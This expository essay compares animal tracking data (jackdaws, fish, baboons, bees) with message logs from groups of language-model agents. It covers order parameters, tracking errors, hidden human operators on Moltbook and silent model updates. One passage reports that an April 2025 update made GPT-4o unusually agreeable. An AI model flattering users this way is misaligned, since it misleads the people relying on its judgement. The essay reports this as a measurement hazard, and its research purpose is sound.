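# How animal movement data differ from logs of interacting AI agents

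## How animal groups are measured and what a log of AI agents contains

Collective behaviour is coordinated activity that arises when the members of a group respond to one another, as when a flock of birds turns or an audience falls into rhythmic clapping. Biologists and physicists study it mostly in animals. They film a group, extract positions and velocities, and compute a small set of measures from these. Programs built on language models can also form groups, in which they write messages to one another and divide up tasks. Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about these groups as about flocks, often using the same mathematics. Whether that mathematics applies depends on what the animal movement data and the programs' logs contain.

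### Tracked animals

Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019) filmed jackdaws, small crows that flock in winter, for *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*. They set four synchronized cameras on the ground, pointed them at the sky and recorded 60 frames a second. Software located each bird in the four images, combined the views into a three-dimensional position, and linked positions from frame to frame. This produced a trajectory for each bird, a record of its positions over time from which its velocity can be calculated. The rows below show this layout with invented numbers for two birds in two successive frames.

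| Time (s) | Bird | Position x, y, z (m) | Velocity x, y, z (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 17 | 12.40, 3.10, 48.20 | 9.6, 1.2, 0.0 |
| 0.000 | 18 | 14.05, 4.30, 47.90 | 9.0, 1.8, 0.6 |
| 0.017 | 17 | 12.56, 3.12, 48.20 | 9.6, 1.2, 0.0 |
| 0.017 | 18 | 14.20, 4.33, 47.91 | 9.0, 1.8, 0.6 |

Researchers calculate the velocities in the last column from the positions the cameras record. The simplest way is to divide an insect's displacement between two consecutive frames by the time between them, as *Experimental evidence of male–male interaction in laboratory swarms of Anopheles gambiae mosquitoes* does with frames 1/80 or 1/170 of a second apart. This turns small errors in position into large errors in velocity, so Sinhuber, van der Vaart and colleagues (2019), in *Three-dimensional time-resolved trajectories from laboratory insect swarms*, smoothed the tracks of midges over nine frames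 before computing anything else. Their published files have one line for each insect at each moment and eleven columns: an identity number, three coordinates, the time, three components of velocity and three of acceleration. Even short recordings produce a lot of data. *Compound-V formations in shorebird flocks* obtained about 1.6 million positions from eighteen flocks, none filmed for longer than 13.2 seconds.

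### Agents and their message logs

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. There are often many billions of them, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. At a sampling temperature near zero, the program nearly always takes the most probable token, and higher temperatures make it draw less probable ones more often. To compute these probabilities, the model produces many intermediate numbers called activations, which are the nearest counterpart to the activity of an animal's nerve cells. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save its activations.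 Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as models whose parameters anyone can download.

An agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it reads text, writes text and may use tools such as a web search or a file editor. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* gives a similar short definition. An agent's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including instructions, tool descriptions, earlier messages and search results. Context matters more for an agent than anything comparable would for a bird, because the model retains nothing from one call to the next. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) explains that in coding assistants, the surrounding program rebuilds the whole context for every call. An agent can therefore use yesterday's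 exchange only if a program puts a record of it into today's context.

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reconstructed what an agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has in its context when it writes a post. For one representative agent, about 25,300 tokens of instructions and other fixed material came before any social content. Posts that an agent had browsed but not stored had no effect on what it wrote next.

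Two agents can be copies that run on the same weights and differ only in their inputs and in the random sampling of their outputs. Animals have no exact equivalent, because even genetically identical animals have bodies and nervous systems that develop separately.

A group of AI agents leaves behind a message log, a time-stamped record of what the agents sent, received and did with tools. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a team of agents plans a three-day visit to Walt Disney World. The rows below condense part of that example and add clock times and recipients. The original numbers its steps and has no field for either.

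| Time | Sender | Recipient | Text | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Search agent | Planner | Ticket types found | Web search for three-day tickets |
| 10:02:19 | Planner | Verifier | Draft plan with one park a day | None |
| 10:02:26 | Verifier | Planner | Plan is feasible | None |
| 10:02:31 | Planner | User | Final recommendation | None |

The bird table gains rows at a fixed rate whether or not anything of interest happens, while the agent table gains a row only when an agent acts. The bird table also records positions, so subtracting one from another gives a distance in metres. The agent table records text, such as "Draft plan with one park a day" and "Plan is feasible", so somebody must choose a method for turning text into numbers before calculating a difference, and different methods will give different answers.

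Logs also vary in what they contain. The full traces that Chen and colleagues collected include the agent's complete input and output at every step. *AgentTune* (2026) has a light log format that records only the content and a full one that adds the probability of each token. Some of the GitHub logs in *GH-AWTrace* (2026) give the size and location of a prompt file but not its text. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, found that logging systems widely capture single model calls and tool calls but capture the links between agents less consistently. So although an operator could keep a full log, any particular log may be incomplete.

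### Three questions about a group

The measures that researchers apply to trajectories answer three questions.

Researchers usually measure how ordered a moving animal group is by its polarization, the length of the average of all members' unit heading vectors. Polarization is near zero when the animals head in unrelated directions and near one when they fly or swim in the same direction. It is calculated from the animals' velocities at a single instant and does not depend on their positions. Order need not involve movement. In *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009) mention tropical fireflies that flash in unison.

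Measuring how far correlations reach requires the animals' positions as well as their velocities. The researcher subtracts the group's average velocity from each animal's own, then checks whether the small deviations that remain are similar in animals that are close together. The correlation length is the distance over which this similarity persists. It can be much longer than the distance over which animals respond to each other directly. Cavagna and colleagues illustrate this with the game of telephone, in which each player whispers only to the next, but the phrase may pass through many players before it is garbled.

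To work out which animals influence which, a researcher needs to track at least two animals over time without losing their identities. *Understanding how animal groups achieve coordinated movement* (Herbert-Read, 2016) describes a method in which one bird is probably following another if it repeatedly makes the same turns shortly afterwards. Transfer entropy is a more general version of this method. It measures how much one animal's past improves the prediction of a second animal's next state, given the second animal's own past.

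All three can be measured in the same group. *Self-reorganization and Information Transfer in Massive Schools of Fish* measures polarization, the correlation of velocities over distance and the delays between swimmers in a turn. The three measures can also give different results. Cavagna and colleagues describe a group in which everyone follows one leader, so order is high, but a change of course by any other member has very little effect on the rest. A high value on the first measure is therefore not enough to establish how the order came about, and it is even weaker evidence for agents that share weights.

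### What the measures take for granted

Behind these measures stand assumptions so natural for animals that papers on flocks rarely spell them out. Six of them matter for agents.

Animals move through a space in which distances can be measured. Ling and colleagues found that jackdaws gathering to drive off a predator respond to flockmates within about five metres, whereas jackdaws on their way to roost respond to their seven or eight nearest neighbours, however far away these are. Even the second rule depends on distances, because they determine which neighbours are nearest. Messages between AI agents do not travel through a space with distances of this kind.

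A bird moves continuously between two frames, so its velocity is meaningful and a delay of a fifth of a second may reflect how fast it reacts. The systems that Chen and colleagues recorded work in turns, with exactly one component acting at each step. If the verifier always runs after the planner, that is because a program calls it then. A method that identifies leaders by which component acts first will identify the planner as a leader because of this programmed order.

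The members of an animal group are distinct individuals, each with its own noise. Models of flocking usually give every simulated bird a separate random error in its heading, which in the model of Ling and colleagues represents imperfect sensing. If birds with independent errors still agree, interaction is the obvious candidate explanation. Copies of one language model, however, may agree before they exchange any messages, and a higher sampling temperature does not reliably make them independent. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, Wang (2026) gave four models the states of their neighbours on a grid and a scoring rule that favoured the majority. Every model chose the majority in 256 of 256 queries. Raising the temperature changed the wording of answers but not how often a model picked a lower-scoring option.

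Animals' interactions arise from the animals themselves, so researchers have to discover, for example, which neighbours a starling watches in a flock. In a group of AI agents, someone usually decides in advance which agents observe which. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) treats who observes whom as a design choice, separate from the network over which the agents act. The operator can look up this setting, whereas inferring it from behaviour would introduce error. However, the operator cannot look up how strongly an agent responds to the messages it receives.

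Tracking software loses animals or confuses one with another, mostly during close contact, which is often when the social behaviour of interest takes place (Takahashi and Azechi, 2026, *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Animal Tracking for Behavioral Analysis*). A more fundamental limitation is that a trajectory contains only outward movement. Researchers infer influence from delays and correlations partly because they cannot put the same bird in the same situation hundreds of times, but they can do this with AI agents. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told a model how many accounts it followed and how many of these had shared a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too. They repeated the query 200 times for each combination. The resulting probabilities predicted how far the posts spread in simulated networks of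 1,000 agents, with small deviations for two of the four posts. This worked because the agents had no memory and each query contained only the instructions, the post and the two counts. For agents with long and differing contexts, there would be far more situations to test.

Biologists tend to interpret strong coordination in animal groups as an adaptation, such as a way for a flock to dodge a falcon, because natural selection gives them grounds to look for a benefit. They do not always find one. Herbert-Read mentions a marine worm that forms rotating mills at high density for no known reason. Groups of language-model agents have no comparable evolutionary past. They are trained, and people set them up for particular purposes, but whether a highly ordered group serves those purposes well is a separate question.

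### Animal records without positions

Some research on animal groups starts from records of behaviour rather than trajectories. Biologists have long worked out dominance orders by tallying which animals attack which and which give way. They follow how a honeybee swarm chooses a nest site by counting the dances that scout bees perform for each candidate site. Others draw contact networks from records of which animals touch or feed each other. A record of fights contains no distances, only the time, attacker, target and outcome of each fight, which is close to the time, sender, recipient and text in a message log.

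Other studies fall between movement data and message logs. *Collective Movement in the Wintering Oriental Storks (Ciconia boyciana)* studies movement but records events in which one bird sets off and others follow or stay. The first bird to leave was followed more often when it had spent longer handling food, and also in larger flocks. The observers could not mark individual birds, so the data lack the lasting identities that a message log normally has.

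Language-model agents can also produce movement data. In a further experiment, Wang placed twelve language-model "particles" on a circular track with three lanes, six travelling in each direction, and let each one see two cells ahead and behind. They had positions and headings, and in several runs they sorted themselves into one-way lanes. A physicist could measure the order in that traffic much as in a crowd of pedestrians. How a group can be measured therefore depends on the kind of record as well as on whether its members are animals or machines. Some measures need only a list of who did what and when, while others need a space, a clock that runs between events, or individuals whose errors are independent. Which of these measures still work when the data are message logs rather than trajectories?

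## What animal tracking misses and what message logs miss

Software estimates an animal's trajectory from video or satellite signals in several steps, and each step can introduce errors that look like behaviour. A message log has few such errors because the program that passes messages between agents can save exact copies, but the log may leave out much of what shaped the agents' behaviour.

### From camera frame to trajectory

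Animal tracking records positions in camera frames or GPS fixes, and the interval between them limits what researchers can observe. The loggers in *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons* took five fixes a second. The collars in *Deriving spatially explicit direct and indirect interaction networks from animal movement data* took one about every half hour, and the study counted two animals as having met if their fixes were within 10 metres and one minute of each other. It could not detect meetings that began and ended between fixes. Position errors also limit what tracking can show. The GPS collars on chacma baboons in *Baboon travel progressions as a “social spandrel” in collective animal behaviour* were accurate to within five metres, and often much better. An error of a few metres hardly affects a troop's recorded route, but it can change which of two companions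 appears closer to a baboon.

With video, software must next detect the animals in each frame. It can miss an animal hidden behind another, or one that stays still. In *Development of a New Method to Track Multiple Honey Bees* (2014), Kimura, Ohashi and colleagues tracked 16 bees in a circular arena with their own program, K-Track, and with the widely used Ctrax. Ctrax finds animals by subtracting an image of the background, so when a bee rested for a long time, Ctrax treated it as background and lost it permanently.

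When tracking software links detections from frame to frame, it may swap the identities of two animals that touch or cross, and each trajectory then follows the wrong animal. Of 84 encounters between bees, K-Track mishandled 7 and Ctrax mishandled 24. All seven of K-Track's failures happened near the wall, where bees have to turn and the program's assumption that they walk straight ahead is wrong.

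Newer programs keep track of identities much better. Torrents, Costa and de Polavieja (2026), in *New idtracker.ai rethinks multi-animal tracking as a representation learning problem*, tested several versions of their software on 33 videos of flies, zebrafish and mice. The software learns to recognize each animal by its appearance, so a mix-up at one crossing need not carry over to the rest of the video. The average score for how consistently each trajectory keeps the right identity over complete videos rose from 98.24% for the original version to 99.82% for the new one. Even with crossings left out, the original version scored only 69.66% on its worst video, which showed 100 flies.

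An error of 0.18% is very roughly six seconds per animal per hour. That makes no difference to an animal's average speed, but it could matter a great deal if a fight took place in those six seconds. In an October 2026 review of the field, Takahashi and Azechi point out that a single identity switch can reverse the apparent direction of an approach. They also warn that tracking programs' confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities, and that serious errors can occur where confidence is high. Error rates may also differ between experimental groups. If a drug makes mice huddle, the software may mix them up more often, and those errors will account for part of the drug's apparent effect on their social behaviour.

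Gaps remain where the software found no animal, and researchers often fill them by interpolation, which estimates the missing positions from the frames on either side. According to Takahashi and Azechi, drawing a straight line across the gap works well when the gap is short and the animals are mostly still, but poorly when they are active throughout. They recommend recording which positions the software measured, which it reconstructed and which a person corrected. A researcher can then use the reconstructed frames to estimate how far an animal travelled but exclude them when counting brief contacts.

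Some animals in a group are never tracked. Farine, Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues (2016), in *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement*, fitted GPS collars to 25 olive baboons in Kenya. The whole troop had 46 members, according to *Locomotor compromises maintain group cohesion in baboon troops on the move*, and many of the young were too small for a collar. Missing members distort even simple measures. *Effects of Number of Animals Monitored on Representations of Cattle Group Movement* compared subsets of a herd with the whole herd and found that the estimated speed of the herd's centre was higher and more variable when fewer cattle were included. Grazing cattle wander in different directions, so their movements largely cancel out when averaged over a whole herd, but not over two or three animals. The effect on estimates of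 influence can be worse. If an uncollared juvenile sets off and two collared adults follow it one after the other, one adult will appear in the data to be following the other.

### Noise that looks like a rule of interaction

Researchers try to use the finished trajectories to infer rules of interaction, such as how strongly a fish speeds up to reach a neighbour at a given distance. Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014), in *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions in flocking and schooling*, showed that such rules can appear in data from individuals that do not respond to each other. They simulated pairs of particles moving along a shared path, either side by side or in single file, and added random displacements to their positions. When they analysed the tracks as if they were animal tracks, particles in single file seemed to speed up to catch a distant neighbour ahead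 and slow down when it was close. These results resembled published ones for two species of fish, and the results for side-by-side pairs resembled those for pigeons.

Perna and colleagues explain this with two birds sitting on a moving boat. The true distance between them, d, never changes, but the recorded distance at time t includes a tracking error, e(t):

recorded distance = d + e(t)

If errors in successive frames are independent, the next recorded distance will on average be the true distance d, so the expected change is −e(t), where e(t) is the current error. Suppose two birds stay one metre apart but one frame records 1.2 metres. The next frame will on average record one metre, so the birds will seem to move closer, which looks like attraction. After a frame that records 0.8 metres, they will seem to move apart, which looks like collision avoidance. Errors that persist over several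 frames, as they may when tracking software uses earlier positions to predict the next one, also produce an apparent tendency to align. In the simulations, they also produced a false leader when two particles moved in single file, because the one in front seemed to turn first and the other to follow.

Fish in a school may still respond to one another. The random displacements in the simulation can also represent real movements, in which an animal drifts from its preferred place and returns. The trajectories alone may not be enough to distinguish these movements from tracking errors, so researchers need to measure the size and duration of those errors.

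Even with a correct model, some parts of a rule are easier to recover than others. In *Bayesian Inference for Identifying Interaction Rules in Moving Animal Groups*, Mann (2011) simulated 25 particles with known rules and tried to recover those rules from ten recorded time steps. The method starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and narrows it with every observation. When the particles started from random positions, the method needed only a couple of steps to find the interaction radius, the distance within which they responded to one another. Once the particles had settled into a rotating mill, it could not find the radius, because they were all within range of one another and the data contained no information about what happened beyond that range.

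Mann also tested the effect of recording more often than the particles changed direction. Assuming a response in every frame led to underestimates of attraction and alignment and an overestimate of noise in the movement. Estimates of the radius became less certain but showed little consistent bias. Treating the response rate as another unknown removed the bias in the strengths. The wrong time scale therefore distorted estimates of how strongly individuals interact more than estimates of who interacts with whom.

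Message logs gain a row only when an agent acts, so they avoid the sampling problem. But they have a close equivalent of the problem with the mill. If a verifier agent has only received sound plans, its log contains no evidence of how it would respond to a bad one.

### What a message log can leave out

If the program that runs an agent saves every context, output and tool call, the log gives the exact sender, recipient, order and wording of every message, so nobody has to detect messages or guess who sent them. The log still misses anything the program does not save or cannot record.

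Message logs often omit the instructions an agent runs under. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) prints the rules for one cautious agent on Moltbook, which were to start new threads only when it had something substantive to say and to disengage if another agent challenged it. Someone who saw only its posts might conclude that the other agents had discouraged it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files that operators on the site use to set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. One of these, MEMORY.md, carries information from one session to the next. If its contents change between two runs, the agent may behave differently even though nobody has sent it a message.

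Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and some providers withhold this text or supply only a summary. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) considers the reasoning especially important because an agent's intentions often appear there before it acts on them. In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate item, which a log may omit even if it contains every prompt and response.

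Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. If one agent edits a shared file and another reads it an hour later, a log of messages shows no contact between them. A log that includes tool calls shows both events, but someone still has to connect them. Tracking the spread of disease among animals involves a similar problem, since an animal can pick up a pathogen that another left behind earlier. The GPS study with half-hourly fixes therefore estimated indirect contacts separately from direct ones.

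Failed actions help explain results, though they are easy to discard as clutter. In the evaluations for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), agents that fixed a faulty tool call or a failure to follow instructions during a run were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed. The researchers also used the logs to find a major bug in the program around one of the agents, but only after they had finished evaluating it.

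Finally, the model itself can change. Operators often use a model that runs on a provider's computers, and the log records only the name they asked for. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed the update within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) note in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. They also collected 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months, using a field that the company supplies to identify the configuration behind each answer. None of the six was stable, including those with a fixed date in the name. A new value in this field shows that the configuration changed, but not how much the answers changed.

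A provider might also send some requests to a cheaper model without saying so, which *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to detect. This is harder because honest providers also make undocumented changes to settings and default instructions. Small changes are easier to find when a provider returns token probabilities. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) detected one extra training step.

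For research on groups, a silent update is worse than a random error because it can affect every copy of a model at once. If an update makes ten agents more agreeable on the same afternoon, they may seem to have influenced one another. The update would be a common driver, an outside input that affects several individuals at once and so correlates their behavior without any contact between them.

### Human operators on Moltbook

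People are another outside influence that a log may not show. Within days of Moltbook's opening in January 2026, its agents seemed to have founded a religion and written manifestos against humanity. Security researchers then found the site's database unprotected. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but about 17,000 human accounts were behind them, and anyone with access to the exposed system could post under any agent's name.

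Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to try to separate human influence from the agents' own activity. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post, but a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of the gaps between each agent's posts. An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of about 0.2. With gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, the mean is the same but the coefficient is about 1.4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by humans.

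The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also traced six themes that had attracted attention and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. The supposed religion, the claims of consciousness and the promotion of cryptocurrency all began with agents that posted irregularly. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instruction file, which suggested posts about helping one's human.

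A 44-hour shutdown provided a partial check. Operators had to log their agents in again afterwards, and irregular posters made up 87.7% of agents active in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that irregular agents had attentive owners but does not establish who wrote any particular post. The paper is inconsistent on this point, because elsewhere it attributes a rise in regular posters after the restart to agents that needed no manual reconfiguration.

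The classification has other weaknesses, most of which Li acknowledges. Li had no posts of known origin to test it against, and 82% of the agents had posted too rarely to classify. Extending the observation period from ten days to fourteen lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points among the agents already under observation. Technical trouble may also make an agent post irregularly, and a person could prompt one on a regular schedule. The figures are better evidence that human prompting was widespread than of how widespread it was.

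Some of the activity would also have misled a study of influence. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the main comment analysis, and when several of them commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li suspects that a single operator ran the accounts with a script, but a method that infers influence from short delays would identify them as four closely linked agents. A public record can also omit the sender. In the full set of comments, 39% had no author's name.

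Timing can at most show that someone prompted an agent during the observation period. It cannot reveal instructions that an operator wrote beforehand, and an agent that acts at perfectly regular intervals may be following such instructions closely. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that wherever people can instruct agents in private, no observer can tell from a single post whether the agent acted on its own. A reply that comes faster than a person could have written and sent an instruction is some evidence of autonomy, but a slow reply does not indicate whether a person was involved. The operator's own records could settle many of these cases, so it is worth distinguishing a full log from the public posts that outsiders collect.

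### What an agent read and what it used

Even if an operator keeps everything, the log shows the exact context behind every output but not which part of that context made a difference. If a planner reads three messages that recommend the same hotel and then books it, any of the three may have led to the booking. The planner might also have chosen that hotel without reading any of them.

Animal researchers face a similar gap between what an animal could see and what it responded to. Farine and colleagues used collars on the Kenyan baboons to record the positions of up to 24 companions for each animal. To find out which companions mattered, they picked 100,000 moments at random and used the movements of different sets of companions to predict where a baboon would be up to twenty minutes later. Four to six neighbours gave the best predictions. Over periods longer than ten minutes, a baboon's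 usual companions predicted its position better than those that had been nearest at the start.

Neighbours in a travelling troop move together, so an animal can be a good predictor of a baboon's movement even if the baboon is watching a different one. In another simulation by Perna and colleagues, three particles ignored each other, yet in the resulting data each seemed to respond to the other two.

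Researchers who study agents have an advantage because the context is a complete list of what the agent could have used, whereas a baboon's view has to be reconstructed. The log does not show which messages influenced the agent, but researchers can investigate this by running the agent again with one message removed or by examining the model's activations.

### What counts as one individual

A fish has the same body throughout a video. Software may confuse it with another fish, but there is always a correct answer that a person can try to check, even when recognition fails badly. Rodriguez, Noshahri and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, trained software to recognize ten rats. It identified 95% of images correctly when they came from the recording session it had trained on, but only 17% (guessing would give about 10%) when they came from a different session with the same rats. Training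 on several sessions raised the 17% to 44%.

An agent's label can be correct without referring to one continuing thing. The invented rows below describe four runs with the same sender in the message log.

| Run | Sender | Model version | Memory file at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Planner | A | 40 notes |
| Tuesday | Planner | A | Empty after a restart |
| Wednesday, first session | Planner | B | 12 notes |
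| Wednesday, second session | Planner | B | 12 notes |

Whether these sessions count as one individual depends on the question. Someone measuring how strongly model A responds to criticism can combine Monday and Tuesday if the notes make little difference, but should leave out Wednesday. Someone calculating transfer entropy needs the planner's own past, and on Tuesday the planner no longer had access to its past from Monday. The two Wednesday sessions share a name, but they ran at the same time and neither could read the other's messages, so for most purposes they are two individuals.

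Ristea and Mavroudis call an identifier stable over a given period or group of users if it leads to the same configuration every time, including the same weights, instructions, tools and settings. By this standard "Planner" is stable within each run but not over the week. Wang and colleagues similarly do not count a fixed name in a log as a record of an agent's execution context unless the log also tracks its changing state. An operator who saves the model version, instructions, memory file and session number with each message can decide later which runs to treat as one individual.

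## Measuring order in groups that have no positions

Once researchers know which records belong to which individual, they can use an order parameter to measure how alike the individuals are acting at a given moment. This is a single number for the whole group, near zero when members act without relation to each other and near one when they act alike. For moving animals, the usual order parameter is polarization, which depends on headings. Agents that exchange text have no headings, so researchers have to calculate an order parameter from something else. Their choice affects what zero and one mean, and what value to expect from agents that ignore each other.

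### Polarization and rotation

Each animal's unit heading vector u is an arrow of length one that points where the animal is heading. For N animals, polarization is the length of the average arrow:

polarization = |u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N| / N

Cavagna and colleagues found an average of 0.96 in 24 flocks of starlings.

In a mill, fish circle a common centre in a highly organized way, but their headings cancel out and polarization is near zero. Tunstrøm, Katz and colleagues (2013), in *Collective States, Multistability and Transitional Behavior in Schooling Fish*, therefore used a second measure for golden shiners, small fish that they filmed in a shallow tank. For each fish, they took the angle α between its heading and the line from the school's centre to the fish:

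rotation = |sin α₁ + sin α₂ + … + sin α_N| / N

A fish that swims directly away from the centre adds 0 to the sum. A fish that circles the centre adds +1 or −1, depending on its direction, so rotation is 1 when all the fish circle the same way.

Tunstrøm and colleagues called a school polarized when polarization was above 0.65 and rotation below 0.35, milling when rotation was above 0.65 and polarization below 0.35, and a swarm when both were below 0.35. Groups of 30 fish were polarized 57% of the time and milling 3% of the time. Groups of 300 were polarized 5% of the time and milling 45% of the time. The larger schools had mostly switched to another kind of order, but someone who measured only polarization would have concluded that they were less ordered.

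Both measures need one vector per member, and the vectors must share the same axes so that they can be added. Rotation also needs positions, so it has no obvious counterpart for agents that only exchange text. A high value is evidence of coordination only if no direction was favoured in advance. Fish that each turn to face a current will have a polarization near one even if they ignore each other. The shiners' mills turned clockwise and counter-clockwise equally often, so the tank does not seem to have favoured either direction.

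Polarization can also miss order when a group splits into two streams moving in opposite directions. *Cluster dynamics and cluster size distributions in systems of self-propelled particles* (2014) handles this case by doubling every angle before averaging. Headings of 0 and 180 degrees become 0 and 360 degrees, which are the same direction, so the measure based on doubled angles equals 1, while ordinary polarization equals 0.

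Even random headings rarely cancel out completely. The length of their vector sum grows roughly as √N, so polarization, which is that length divided by N, shrinks roughly as 1/√N. *Kinetic theory for systems of self-propelled particles with metric-free interactions* (2012) derives an approximate value of 7/(8√N) for headings in a plane. The more exact coefficient for large groups is √π/2, or about 0.886. The average polarization is therefore about 0.28 for ten animals with random headings and about 0.03 for a thousand.

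### Votes and other choices

A vote between two options is like a heading on a line. A researcher can score each yes as +1 and each no as −1, average the scores and take the absolute value. Eight yes votes and two no votes give an order of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. An order of one means the group is unanimous, and zero means it is evenly split. *Clustering and ordering in cell assemblies with generic asymmetric aligning interactions* (2020) uses the same formula for cells on a ring, each pointing clockwise or anticlockwise. It also gives the expected value for random directions, which is about 0.25 for ten cells.

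That baseline assumes that both options are equally likely before the agents interact. If each of ten agents would say yes 90% of the time when asked separately, order will average about 0.8 before any of them has sent a message. Copies of one model may well share such a preference, and the resulting order isn't evidence that they influenced each other.

An average vote near zero is also ambiguous, because it could come from two committed camps or from agents with no firm view. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 groups of agents, normally 32 to a group, that discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They sampled each agent's vote five times per round and averaged the results, so an agent's opinion could take six values from −1 to +1. To distinguish committed camps from uncommitted agents, they calculated conviction, the average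 of the squared opinions. Two equal camps at +1 and −1 have a conviction of 1, while agents whose opinions are all +0.2 or −0.2 have a conviction of 0.04. El and colleagues call the state with two camps "polarization", which is nearly the opposite of what the word means for a flock.

The baseline for conviction is 1/5, the average for agents that always vote at random. It is above zero because five random votes never cancel out exactly. El and colleagues found that conviction rose during the discussions for all four models and both kinds of question. They set the boundaries between indifference, opposing camps and consensus so that about a third of the observations fell into each. The overall shares are therefore uninformative, but the shift over time from indifference towards consensus is a real result.

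When there are more than two options, a simple measure of order is the share of agents that made the most popular choice. Another is based on entropy, which measures how evenly choices are spread. If pᵢ is the share of agents that chose option i, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_k log₂ p_k)

With k options, the entropy H is zero when everyone chooses the same one and log₂ k when all are equally popular, so order can be defined as 1 − H/log₂ k. Suppose ten agents choose among four hotels. If seven pick one hotel and the other three each pick a different one, order is 0.32. If those three all pick the same hotel, order is 0.56, although the most popular hotel has 70% of the agents in both cases. Random choices would give about 0.1 on average.

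Neither measure accounts for how similar the options are, but polarization does. Polarization is 0.71 if half of a flock flies north and half flies east, and zero if half flies north and half flies south. An entropy measure that treats the four compass directions as unrelated categories gives 0.5 for both flocks.

Someone also has to decide which answers count as the same choice, and how to count an answer that offers several. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The paper re-examines *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which studied how similar models' answers to open-ended prompts are and described the answers to nearly the same prompt as two clusters. A language model labelled each answer by what it compared time to, and 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Schaeffer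 and colleagues then converted the entropy into an effective number of comparisons, meaning the number of equally common comparisons that would have the same entropy. This was 6.2 for all answers, including 132 that offered several metaphors, but 1.9, less than a third as many, for answers that committed to one.

### The average of many texts

Most messages are free text rather than votes. To compare them, researchers usually run each one through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers. The list can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the model is trained so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is one if they point the same way and zero if they are at right angles.

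The formula for polarization also works on these arrows. A researcher can scale them to length one, average them, and measure the length of the result. A length of one means that all the texts have the same embedding. A length of zero would require the arrows to cancel out, which they hardly ever do. The measure also loses important distinctions. "Plan is feasible" and "Plan is not feasible" share a topic and almost all their words, so their embeddings may be close even though the two verifiers disagree.

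To find the value for unrelated texts, square the length of the average. This produces the cosine of every text with every text, including itself, divided by N². The N cosines of texts with themselves are all one. If the other pairs have an average cosine c, then

length = √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × c)

Suppose an embedding model gives unrelated texts an average cosine of 0.3. For ten such texts, the mean vector has a length of √(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or about 0.61. Adding texts shrinks the 1/N term (0.1 here) toward zero, but the average cosine stays at 0.3, so the length never falls below √0.3, or about 0.55. The table compares this with the baselines for headings and votes.

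| Group size | Random headings in a plane | Random yes/no votes | Unrelated texts, average cosine 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

A polarization of 0.55 in a flock of 1,000 birds would be strong evidence that something had aligned them, but the same value for 1,000 texts may mean only that the embedding model places all texts in roughly the same part of its space.

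Neuroscientists have a correction for the effect of group size, because they average unit vectors to test whether nerve cells fire at a consistent point in a brain rhythm. *Movement-related coupling of human subthalamic nucleus spikes to cortical gamma* warns that small samples inflate the length of the average. It recommends the following quantity instead:

N/(N − 1) × (length² − 1/N)

This equals the average cosine over all pairs of different vectors, which *Ripples reflect a spectrum of synchronous spiking activity* computes by leaving out each vector's comparison with itself. For the ten unrelated texts, this average is the baseline, 0.3. A researcher can then rescale any average cosine c as (c − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), so that unrelated texts score zero and identical ones score one.

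### Different contributions to one task

All of these measures treat order as similarity, but agents that divide up work are supposed to act differently from one another. Suppose four agents have four files to edit and each takes a different one. The entropy measure gives an order of zero, the score for the most scattered choices possible, even though the agents have coordinated perfectly.

A better measure for such a group counts the constraints that its joint output fails to meet:

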